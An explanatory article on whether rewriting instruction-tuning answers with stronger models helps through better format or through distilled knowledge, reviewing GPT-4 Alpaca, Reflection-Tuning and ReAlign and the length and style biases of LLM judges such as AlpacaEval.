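# Rewriting instruction data with stronger models: better format or distilled teacher knowledge?

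## What changes when a stronger model rewrites training answers

Supervised fine-tuning usually follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a much smaller set of questions paired with answers, and training adjusts its weights to make each answer more probable given its question. These sets vary widely in size and origin. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 pairs, three quarters of them from web forums and similar sites. Alpaca, a set from the same year, has 52,000 pairs with answers written by an OpenAI model. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems that recurs throughout this literature, has about 7,500 training problems with solutions by human writers.

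Researchers often replace the answers in an existing instruction dataset before training a model on it. The model being trained is the student, and the model that writes the new answers is the rewriter. The rewriter is usually stronger than the student, but it can also be equally strong or be the student itself. When the student rewrites the answers, the procedure is called self-rewriting.

A stronger model can rewrite a training answer by reformatting it or by generating a new one from scratch. In reformatting, the model receives the question, the existing answer and a description of the desired format, and returns a new version of the answer that is meant to keep the same content. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes one such method, ReAlign. In regeneration, the model receives only the question and a prompt, and writes a new answer. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 do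 this for several datasets with human-written solutions in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*.

In practice, regenerating answers and reformatting them overlap. For ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Ren, Wu and Liu told GPT-4 which option was correct and withheld only the human explanation. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) gave their rewriters the reference answers and up to three attempts to match them. A regenerated set can therefore keep the final results of the old one. Reformatting can also change the content. The ReAlign prompt includes instructions to change only the format and keep the meaning, but also to make sure the revised answer is correct. If the old answer was wrong, no output can satisfy both instructions. The average GSM8K answer also grew from 131 tokens to 328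 under ReAlign, and headings and numbering are unlikely to account for all of that increase.

LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 student model, scored 46.8% on GSM8K after training on the original answers and 56.6% after training on the ReAlign versions. In the ReAlign versions, the layout was different, length increased 2.5-fold, GPT-3.5's phrasing replaced that of the human writers, and some content may have changed too. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much each change contributed to the 9.8-point gain.

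### The routes to a higher score

An answer's form is its layout, order and phrasing. The format effect is the part of the gain from rewriting that remains when the rewrite changes the form but not the content.

Elaboration is added steps or detail that the student could have produced itself. Transferred knowledge is a fact, correction or solution method that the student could not have produced before training. Both depend on the student, so the same added sentence can be elaboration for a strong student and transferred knowledge for a weak one.

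Familiarity is how probable an answer already is for the student before training. The usual measure is perplexity. For an answer *r* of *N* tokens to a question *q*, under a student *M*,

$$\mathrm{PPL}_M(r \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P_M(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})\right)$$

where $P_M(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$ is the probability that the student assigns to token *t* given the question and the tokens before it. Perplexity is one over the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means high familiarity.

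Wording alone can greatly change an answer's perplexity. Ren, Wu and Liu had GPT-4 paraphrase its own GSM8K answers and sorted the versions by perplexity under the student model, Mistral-7B. The low-perplexity group averaged 2.20 and the high-perplexity group 5.58, or typical token probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.18, even though the answers were supposed to mean the same thing. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of form, because nearly every change of form also changes how familiar the text is to the student.

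*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) instead treats perplexity as a measure of how difficult an answer is to generate, and uses it to choose training examples. The two readings are compatible as long as we keep track of what is being compared. High perplexity may well mark a hard problem when the questions differ, but when two answers address the same question, any difference in perplexity has to come from the answers. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) make this distinction explicitly in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, and the second comparison is the one that matters for rewriting.

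Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) argue in *From Style to Facts* that form and knowledge aren't separate things, because a tone is also a piece of knowledge, just a very small one. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, and an evaluator model matched 96.3% of the answers to the right tone. When they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles about events after its training cutoff, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. But the tone experiment required the model to learn about five bits of information and the Wikipedia experiment hundreds of facts, and the training format also differed, so the gap doesn't show that fine-tuning teaches style and fails to teach facts.

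A student that learns to number its steps has also learned something from the rewriter, so it seems best not to separate better format from distilled knowledge by kind of content. But the student could already have numbered its steps before training if a prompt had asked for it. Researchers can at least check what a student could do before training.

Many evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Any bias the judge has toward a particular format should be considered separately from changes in the student, because it affects only the measurement. If the judge gives higher scores to answers with headings and numbered lists, a student that has learned to produce them will score higher even if its answers are no more correct or useful. Maths tests with a single right answer mostly avoid this problem, but the form of an answer can still affect how a script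 scores it. *Reformatted Alignment* scores GSM8K by the last number in the student's output, so a student that reaches the right result and then adds a remark with another number in it is marked wrong.

### One answer in four versions

A GSM8K problem illustrates the routes. The task is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The table shows the dataset's two-line arithmetic solution, slightly condensed, next to three rewritten versions. The last row needs a faulty original, so it assumes that the solution's writer doubled 48 instead of halving it.

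| Version | Answer | Routes it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48/2 = 24 clips in May. 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether. Answer: 72. | None; this is the baseline |
| Numbered layout | 1. May: 48/2 = 24 clips. 2. Both months: 48 + 24 = 72 clips. Answer: 72. | Form; familiarity |
| Steps added | She sold 48 clips in April. "Half as many" means dividing by 2, so she sold 48/2 = 24 in May. The question covers both months, so add them: 48 + 24 = 72. Answer: 72. | Elaboration, or transferred knowledge if the student could not write the new steps; form; familiarity |
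| Error corrected | Before: 48 × 2 = 96 in May, 48 + 96 = 144 altogether. After: 48/2 = 24 in May, 48 + 24 = 72 altogether. | Transferred knowledge, if the student could not have found the correction; familiarity |

An LLM judge could add a bonus of its own to students trained on the numbered version or the longer one.

The numbered version comes closest to a clean test of form because it keeps every quantity and operation. But a gain from it could come from the layout itself or from the text being more familiar to the model being trained. To tell which, one would have to measure the perplexity of both versions.

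The corrected version of this problem probably doesn't transfer knowledge, because most student models in these studies can already halve 48. The correction is still worth making, since it removes a bad example from the training set. A correction transfers knowledge only when the student would also have got the problem wrong, for instance on a competition problem that it fails every time.

### Why elaboration is the hard case

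The version with added steps contains text that appears nowhere in the original, but that text may not teach the student anything new. A student that already solves such problems will often write "half as many means dividing by 2" unprompted. Comparing the two datasets would show the added text, but not whether the student already knew how to produce it.

To test whether a step added by the rewriter is elaboration or transferred knowledge, researchers can sample many answers from the student before training, giving it the same input the rewriter had (the question, plus the old answer if the rewriter was reformatting). The step counts as elaboration for that student if it appears in any of the answers, and is a candidate for transferred knowledge if it never appears in a large number of them.

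Whether a test shows that the student can already write a step depends partly on the number of samples. If the student writes the step with probability *p* in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* samples is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. With *p* at 5%, the step appears at least once in five samples 23% of the time, and at least once in a hundred samples more than 99% of the time. A step that is absent from five samples could still have a true rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. There is also no natural cut-off for the rate. A student that writes a useful step once in a thousand tries can produce it in some sense, but might still gain a lot from seeing it in every training answer. Anyone who runs the test therefore has to choose a rate and a number of samples in advance and report both.

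Perplexity takes much less compute than generating hundreds of samples, but it can't replace them. Ren, Chen and Liu found that step-by-step and redundant answers often had low perplexity even on tasks where the student was very unlikely to write that way on its own. This is unsurprising because perplexity averages over tokens. In a 300-token answer, a single opening token with a probability of one in a thousand raises perplexity by only about 2%. The rest of the answer may be easy to predict after that opening, so the whole answer can have low perplexity even if the student would almost never start it that way.

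Ren, Wu and Liu ran something close to the sampling test, for a different purpose. They drew five answers per training question from Mistral-7B, kept one correct answer at random, and dropped the question if all five were wrong. When they read the ECQA answers that had passed, they found many that rested on unsound reasoning. This is bound to happen with multiple-choice questions, because five random guesses among five options include the right one 67% of the time. A correct final answer is therefore too weak a sign, and the test has to check for the step itself.

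### What depends on the answer

A rewritten dataset counts as distilled if it passes one model's abilities on to another. The ReAlign paper describes its method as not directly using distilled LLM knowledge. That description is fair if the gain comes from format, since the result is still human data in a clearer layout. But if the gain comes from corrections and methods that the student model lacked, the dataset is distilled regardless of the prompt's instructions, and it may also contain the rewriter's mistakes.

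Rewriting can also cost less when the rewriter only has to rearrange text or phrase it in a way the student already finds probable, because the rewriter then need not be the best model available. Zhang, Dai and Peng collected correct answers from several models and kept, for each question, the one to which the student assigned the highest probability. Mistral-7B averaged 36.3% across coding and maths benchmarks when trained on the selected answers, against 32.7% when trained only on answers from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the strongest model in the pool. However, a weak rewriter will not be able to supply knowledge that the student lacks.

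Whether the gains come from better format or from the teacher's knowledge also bears on what fine-tuning does in general. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. The hypothesis would fit well with large gains from format alone, but large gains from transferred knowledge would count against it.

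Later work on the hypothesis is mixed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) points out that the early evidence came mainly from tests of chat style, which left open whether the hypothesis holds for reasoning and new knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that superficial changes make up a significant part, but not all, of what alignment does. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and ask instead how short a program can bring a pretrained model up to a given score. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% unaided.

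Half a kilobyte of information, enough for a prompt with an example or so, raised one of Olmo 3's maths scores by more than forty points. By itself, a ten-point gain on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that a rewriter taught the student any mathematics. This may apply less to the students of 2023 and 2024, since Olmo 3 is a later model and LLaMA-2-13B probably had less latent mathematical ability.

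## How the main rewriting methods work and what gains they report

Much of the debate about rewritten training data goes back to three methods from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 Alpaca discards the old answer and has a stronger model write a new one. Reflection-Tuning has the rewriter critique the old answer. ReAlign has the rewriter put the old answer into a prescribed format without changing its meaning. Researchers applied all three to the Alpaca dataset and reported gains ranging from about one point to fifty on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

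### GPT-4 Alpaca

Alpaca's 52,000 instructions originally came with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions and had GPT-4 answer each one once. The prompt contained the instruction, any accompanying input text, and a request for a suitable response. It didn't include the old answer or any guidance on layout or style, and the only limit on length was a cap of 512 tokens. Any difference between the two models could therefore end up in the new data, including differences in their knowledge, the way they explain things and the length of their answers.

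The new answers were much longer. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 64.6 tokens per answer in the original Alpaca and 161.8 in the GPT-4 version. The new answers were also less varied. Peng and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each answer and found fewer rare combinations in the GPT-4 set. They suggest this is because Alpaca's makers filtered out near-duplicate instructions during collection. But both sets contain the same instructions, so it seems more likely that GPT-4 answers different questions in more similar ways.

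Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on the new GPT-4 data with Alpaca's training schedule. Crowd workers compared its answers to 252 instructions with those of a LLaMA student trained on the original Alpaca data. On helpfulness, the student trained on GPT-4 data received 54.12% of the votes and the one trained on Alpaca data received 19.74%, with the rest ties. On honesty (which includes giving true information) and harmlessness, ties were the most common verdict, and the student trained on Alpaca data received slightly more votes than the one trained on GPT-4 data.

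The crowd workers' votes are weak evidence for or against GPT-4 having passed on a lot of factual knowledge, even though one might expect such knowledge to bring an advantage on honesty too. The same workers rated the 7-billion-parameter student about level with GPT-4 itself on all three criteria. GPT-4 was far more capable, so such votes probably depend much more on how an answer reads than on whether it is right.

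Peng and colleagues also ran two automatic tests. In the first, GPT-4 judged answers to 80 questions, and the 7B student beat a 13B Alpaca model but stayed behind GPT-4. The second scored answers to about 9,000 tasks with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The old Alpaca student scored higher on average than both the new student and GPT-4. Peng and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 often gave the right short answer and then added words to make it more chat-like, a stylistic habit its student had picked up.

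AlpacaEval, which most later work uses, has 805 instructions. For each one, an LLM judge (usually GPT-4) compares the student's answer with text-davinci-003's, and the student's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on each version of Alpaca under the same conditions, and its win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%.

The benchmark's design partly explains the size of that jump. Its reference answers come from text-davinci-003, which also wrote the old Alpaca answers. A student trained on those answers would win about half the time if it imitated them perfectly, and less often otherwise. Switching to any teacher that the judge prefers to text-davinci-003 removes this limit, whether the judge prefers it for its knowledge or its style.

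### Reflection-Tuning

*Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to revise both the instructions and the answers of an existing dataset. In the first stage, ChatGPT receives an instruction with its answer and criticises the instruction on the complexity of its topic, the detail and knowledge an answer requires, ambiguity, and whether the task involves reasoning. It then writes a new instruction and answers it. In the second stage, ChatGPT criticises the new answer for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and writes a replacement. The student trains on the final pairs, without the critiques.

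Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) later extended the method in *Selective Reflection-Tuning* and published their prompts. They ask ChatGPT why the instruction or the answer "is not good", so it has to find fault even with a good one. They then ask for a new instruction that is "complex and difficult to answer directly", and for answers "as detailed as possible". They never ask ChatGPT to preserve the content of the old answer. This is much closer to regeneration than to reformatting, although ChatGPT is given the answer it is replacing.

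The average Alpaca answer grew from 65.5 tokens to 377.2. The answers' average perplexity given the instruction, measured on LLaMA-2 7B before training, fell from 49.2 to 2.9. Part of that drop is probably because many of the old answers were short, and one unlikely word can dominate the perplexity of a short answer. ChatGPT had also changed the questions, so the two figures are for answers to different questions. Even so, the new text was far easier for the student model to predict, and that familiarity could account for some of its improvement.

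The student trained on this data, Recycled Alpaca 7B, won 76.99% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 26.46% for the original Alpaca 7B. Its answers were also longer, averaging 1,397 on the leaderboard's length measure, compared with 396 for the original. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, but length alone doesn't produce a score this high. A 7B student trained on the LIMA data averaged 1,624 and won only 41.29%.

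The two Alpaca students also had different base models: the original Alpaca 7B was built on LLaMA, and Li and colleagues used LLaMA-2. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7B versions of both base models on the same data mixture, LLaMA-2 scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval and LLaMA scored 48.6%. If that difference carries over to the Alpaca students, the newer base model accounts for roughly nine of the fifty points.

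The base model matters more for the knowledge tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Recycled Alpaca scored 47.55 and the original Alpaca 41.73, a gain of 5.8 points. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, changing the base model alone raised the MMLU score by 4.4 points. The two groups may have run the exam differently, but most of the apparent gain in knowledge could come from LLaMA-2.

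Li and colleagues also rewrote WizardLM, a set of 70,000 examples made by using a language model to turn simple instructions into harder ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on four multiple-choice or similar benchmarks, the original WizardLM 7B scored 54.18 and Alpaca 7B scored 50.21. Models trained on the rewritten datasets scored 56.21 and 56.18, respectively. Their AlpacaEval win rates were also close, at 78.88% and 76.99%. One would expect such similar results if they depended mainly on ChatGPT, its prompts and the shared LLaMA-2 base, and only a little on the original dataset.

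### Letting the student choose

A rewrite can be worse than the original, or a poor match for a particular student model. Selective Reflection-Tuning therefore chooses between the old and new versions of each example using only the probabilities the student assigns to the text, so the student doesn't have to generate anything.

After ChatGPT has revised an instruction, the method computes a score called instruction-following difficulty (IFD) for the old pair and the new pair. For an instruction *x* and an answer *y*,

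$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

where the numerator is the perplexity of the answer given the instruction and the denominator is its perplexity with no instruction at all. If an answer has a perplexity of 10 alone and 8 after the instruction, its IFD is 0.8. A value near 1 means that the instruction hardly helps the student predict the answer. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a difficult instruction, and the method keeps the pair with the higher score. Long answers may score high for a duller reason, though. After a sentence or two, the answer itself makes the topic clear, and the instruction has little left to add.

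After ChatGPT has revised the answer, the method applies a reversed score,

$$\text{r-IFD}(x \mid y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x \mid y')}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}$$

where *y′* is the answer wrapped in a request to guess the instruction. The method keeps the answer with the lower score, which is the one that makes the instruction easier to guess. Code that reverses a linked list scores 0.148 for the instruction "Reverse a linked list". The answer "Declarative sentence" scores 0.921 for a question about what type of sentence someone has written, since many questions could have that answer.

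Finally, the method drops every example for which the student preferred the old answer, so that the remaining answers have a consistent style. This leaves 37,114 of the 52,002 Alpaca examples and 46,325 of the 70,000 WizardLM examples. Every answer the student trains on therefore comes from ChatGPT's revision.

Selection raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 76.99% to 79.58% for Alpaca and from 78.88% to 83.48% for WizardLM. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the Alpaca difference could easily be due to chance. Three human raters also compared the selective WizardLM student with the original WizardLM 7B on 108 instructions. By majority vote, the selective student won 57, tied 23 and lost 28.

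In an ablation, Li and colleagues trained more student models on WizardLM data that ChatGPT had only partly rewritten, or from which the student had selected examples in other ways. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 218 test instructions with those of the student trained with the full selective method, judging each pair in both orders. The closer the wins and losses are in the table, the better the ablation student did.

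| Training data of the other student | Full method wins | Ties | Full method loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WizardLM | 150 | 40 | 28 |
| Instructions rewritten | 143 | 51 | 24 |
| Answers rewritten | 72 | 93 | 53 |
| Both rewritten, no selection | 68 | 97 | 53 |
| Both rewritten, versions picked at random | 81 | 94 | 43 |
| Both rewritten, versions picked by perplexity | 64 | 99 | 55 |

Rewriting only the answers gave most of the full method's gain, while rewriting only the instructions barely helped. The pattern held in a larger test with 1,030 instructions, where the full method won 688 comparisons and lost 146 against the student trained on rewritten instructions, but won 360 and lost 282 against the student trained on rewritten answers.

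The ablation doesn't cleanly separate the effect of new instructions from that of new answers, because ChatGPT also writes a new answer whenever it revises an instruction. So the student with rewritten instructions probably trained on new ChatGPT answers too. These answers seem to have made little difference because ChatGPT had also helped to produce WizardLM. Li and colleagues point out that the answers before and after the instruction-rewriting stage have similar distributions. The student improved when ChatGPT criticised an existing answer and wrote a better one.

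ChatGPT was involved in producing both the original and the rewritten WizardLM answers, so the gain probably doesn't come from replacing a weak model with a strong one. This makes style, elaboration and the judge's preferences more plausible explanations. But rewriting may still have transferred knowledge, because the rewritten answers are about 50% longer and may include more that a LLaMA-2 student doesn't know.

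In the selection tests, picking versions at random did worse than accepting every rewrite, perhaps because it mixed two styles of answer in one training set. Picking by perplexity did about as well as the full method, which led by 64 wins to 55, a difference well within chance. The IFD scores may therefore add little beyond perplexity, which measures how familiar the text is to the model.

Very little data produced most of the gain. A student trained on 926 of the selected WizardLM examples had a 74.29% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 83.21% for one trained on the full 46,325 in the same series of runs. Its MMLU score was slightly higher, at 47.00 against 45.63. So few answers can't teach a student many facts, so most of the win rate presumably comes from something it can learn quickly, such as a way of answering.

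The students also learned a quite narrow skill. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores two-turn conversations out of ten, the selective Alpaca student scored 6.65 for its first answers and 2.89 for its follow-ups. The training data contained only single questions with single answers.

### ReAlign

ReAlign defines 46 types of task and gives each its own written format, since a format that suits an email doesn't suit a maths problem. The email format covers the subject line, greeting, body and closing. The maths format consists of a brief analysis, a numbered solution, a second list with a detailed explanation, and then the result and a conclusion. A classifier built on LLaMA-2-13B assigns each question to a type, and was right on 78% of a small test set.

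For five task types that depend on facts (open questions, fact verification, recommendations, how-to questions and requests for explanation), the pipeline also runs a Google search and gives the rewriter up to five results as evidence. It leaves responses to some other tasks unchanged, such as poems, stories and summaries, because no standard format would suit them.

The rewriter is OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. It receives the question, the old answer, the format and any evidence. It first checks whether the format suits the question and, if not, copies the old answer. The pipeline requests two rewrites of each answer and keeps the longer one.

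Filters then restore the old answer if the new one is less than half as long, if code has appeared or disappeared, or if a rewritten exam answer lacks the correct result. The exam filter excludes maths questions, and *Reformatted Alignment* describes no check that a rewritten maths solution still reaches the right number.

Rewriting left the general datasets mostly unchanged. The table shows the share of answers in which more than a fifth of the words changed, and the AlpacaEval win rates of student models trained on the original and rewritten data. Open-Platypus contains science and logic questions, about 90% of them written by people, and No Robots contains 10,000 examples by skilled human writers.

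| Dataset | Answers changed | Average tokens per answer | Win rate, LLaMA-2-13B | Win rate, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | 28.5% | 225 → 207 | 55.71 → 58.20 | 59.63 → 61.33 |
| No Robots | 15.9% | 212 → 212 | 44.25 → 48.13 | 44.22 → 48.26 |
| Alpaca | 29.9% | 66 → 72 | 46.08 → 49.19 | 51.24 → 52.67 |

Each gain is small for a benchmark with 805 questions, but scores rose in all six cases. MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4 as the judge, also rose in five of six cases, though several of these gains were tiny. The score for LLaMA-2-13B on Open-Platypus fell from 5.94 to 5.88.

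No Robots is the most informative of the three about form because it had the largest gains in win rate, despite having the fewest changed answers and no change in average length. This is roughly the result we would expect if better form helps by itself. But the judge for these win rates was GPT-3.5, which is closely related to the rewriter and may have favored formatting typical of its own model family. On MT-Bench, the No Robots student models gained only 0.14 and 0.02 points.

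Rewriting Alpaca with ReAlign produced a gain of 3.1 points with LLaMA-2-13B, while Reflection-Tuning reported a gain of fifty points for the same dataset with a similar rewriter. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the judges and base models differ, but the treatment of the data differed much more. ReAlign changed under a third of the answers and added about 7 tokens on average, while Reflection-Tuning replaced both instructions and answers and added more than 300 tokens per answer. Light reformatting therefore seems to account for little of the very large gains on AlpacaEval.

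For the maths experiments, the researchers removed the step in which the rewriter decides whether the format fits, so gpt-3.5-turbo rewrote every solution in GSM8K and in MATH, a set of competition problems. This raised LLaMA-2-13B's score on GSM8K from 46.77% to 56.63% and Mistral-7B's from 57.62% to 62.47%. Another table in the same paper gives Mistral-7B 61.25% and 68.16% for what appears to be the same comparison. Both tables show a gain, but their scores for the same dataset differ by about as much as the gain.

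Some of the largest gains came from training on one dataset and testing on another. LLaMA-2-13B scored 25.17% on GSM8K after training on rewritten MATH solutions, compared with 14.48% after training on the originals. On MATH, the rewritten solutions raised its score only from 6.14% to 7.14%. Mistral-7B similarly gained about ten points on GSM8K and two on MATH.

Competition problems may be too hard for these students. But the pattern is easier to explain if rewriting helped them use arithmetic they could already do than if it taught them new mathematics. The scoring may also contribute, since the script grades only the last number and the rewritten solutions train students to end with their answer.

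### ReAlign's claim to avoid distilled knowledge

*Reformatted Alignment* argues that it avoids distilled knowledge because humans supply the preferences and the language model only rebuilds the answers. However, new content can enter the pipeline in several ways.

The formats themselves come partly from stronger language models. According to the published version of *Reformatted Alignment*, the researchers collected answers from GPT-4, Claude-2 and Bard for each type of task, summarised and improved the formats they found, and had four other people choose between the candidates. This can pass on form without passing on facts, so it is compatible with the claim as worded, but it does mean that the students learned a version of the stronger models' style.

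The search step adds facts to the answers. In one example, the question is whether a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors, and the old answer is "True." The new answer is a full paragraph that mentions cleaning schedules, smartphones and a particular Roomba model, and includes a warning that such vacuums may lack the power to deep-clean carpets. Most of this information comes from web pages, so it isn't strictly distilled from a language model. But the change goes beyond format, because it transfers knowledge to any student model that didn't already have it.

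The claim is weakest for maths, where ReAlign reports its headline result. The maths format requires a detailed explanation, but GSM8K's original solutions are often just a few lines of arithmetic, so the rewriter has to supply what is missing. ReAlign also keeps the longer of two attempts, which favours the one with more added explanation. If LLaMA-2-13B could have written these explanations itself, they count as elaboration, but ReAlign doesn't test whether it could. The instruction to keep the original meaning can't settle the question, because an explanation can preserve a solution's meaning and still show the student model a step it didn't know.

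The claim is best supported for No Robots, where most answers kept their original human-written text. The table below shows which explanations each method's main results don't separate.

| Method | Rewriter | Student | What changed | Routes that remain confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Alpaca | GPT-4 | LLaMA 7B; also 13B in the test by Wang and colleagues | Every answer; instructions stayed the same | Form, elaboration, transferred knowledge, familiarity, judge preference |
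| Reflection-Tuning | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Instructions and answers | Form, elaboration, transferred knowledge, familiarity, judge preference; also harder instructions and a newer base model than Alpaca 7B |
| Selective Reflection-Tuning | ChatGPT, with the student choosing between versions | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Answers and many instructions; about a third of examples dropped | Form, elaboration, transferred knowledge, familiarity, judge preference; also the choice of examples |
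| ReAlign, general data | gpt-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B | 16% to 30% of answers, some with facts from web searches | Form, familiarity, judge preference; elaboration and transferred knowledge in some answers |
| ReAlign, maths data | gpt-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B | Every solution, with much longer explanations | Form, elaboration, transferred knowledge, familiarity; also how easily the script finds the result |

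## How much of the reported gain depends on the judge

The AlpacaEval gains, which range from one point for ReAlign to fifty for Reflection-Tuning, are all increases in how often an LLM judge picked the student's answer. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the later version of the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. The judge sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the student's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

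The judge has no correct answer to check against, so it can penalise a false statement only if it detects the error, whereas length, headings and tone are obvious. The benchmark's designers left length and style uncontrolled because human raters showed similar biases on the data they analysed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) later measured the effect by asking a GPT-4 model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Without any further training, the model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose.

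Fine-tuning a model on longer answers can have much the same effect as always asking it for detail. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on only the 1,000 longest examples from a dataset of 70,000. The resulting model beat three baselines, one of them trained on 1,000 LIMA examples, with both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as judges, and it also wrote the longest answers.

### What judges reward

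In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested judges by damaging a model's answers in different ways. They used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions on which a judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. The answers came from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model that had scored well. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini restyle them, with instructions to change only the style and "not correct factual errors". For one version, they instead changed one important fact in each answer by hand. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

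| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| As few different words as possible | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Rude and sarcastic | 96% |

The losses are relative, so a score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the factual errors and to about 15 with the shortened answers.

These changes aren't equally severe. In the published example of a factual error, one recommendation in a long answer about building a chatbot was reversed, but the rest is still correct. The shortened answers lost content as well as words, because the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to remove helpful tips and code comments. Most readers would also mark down an assistant that mocks them. The experiment shows that style alone can change a score much more than one false statement can, but it doesn't show that judges ignore truth.

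Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges for separate verdicts on five criteria before the overall verdict. The prompt told the judges not to favour long answers or answers that resembled their own. Across models, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The judges may be forming one general impression and reporting it under several names, rather than letting style decide the verdict. The paper's factor analysis supports this explanation, since correctness, completeness and style all load about equally on a single factor.

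Arena-Hard scores were weakly linked to measures of knowledge. Among eight leading models, they correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two benchmarks with known correct answers. Those two benchmarks correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, though, the 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

Feuer and colleagues compared training sets, which is closer to the case of rewritten data. They tested fine-tuned Llama-3-8B students on 19 benchmarks with known answers, grouped into measures of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. One student trained on Tulu, a mixture of instruction datasets, and another on Magpie, whose examples all come from an already tuned language model. Some students then went through DPO, a second stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

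| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The Magpie student scored four times as high as the Tulu student on the judged benchmark but lower on everything else. DPO then more than doubled the Magpie student's judged score, while its world knowledge score fell. This isn't a test of rewriting, because the two datasets differ in their questions as well as their answers. But it shows that a model can gain a lot on a judged benchmark while losing measured knowledge, so such a gain is poor evidence that a rewriter has transferred knowledge.

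### Correcting for length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *m* is the evaluated model, *b* is the opponent, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The θ terms are each model's general quality. The length term divides the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, by its standard deviation *s*, then applies the tanh function so that extra length counts for less and less. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction *x*, which may affect the two models differently.

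After fitting the model, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose that two models are equally good, that $\phi_m$ is 1, and that the evaluated model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The correction would lower its win rate from 68% to 50%.

With the correction, the concise and verbose versions of the GPT-4 model scored 41.9% and 51.6%, 10 points apart instead of 41. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (*p* = 0.07). This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings favor long answers more than people's votes do.

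Some sensitivity to length remains after the correction. Claude 2.1's corrected score still ranged from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with verbose ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the corrected score of one Llama-3-8B model between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. The correction also leaves in place any preference for lists or for the judge's own style. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include terms for these features, but they tested only length.

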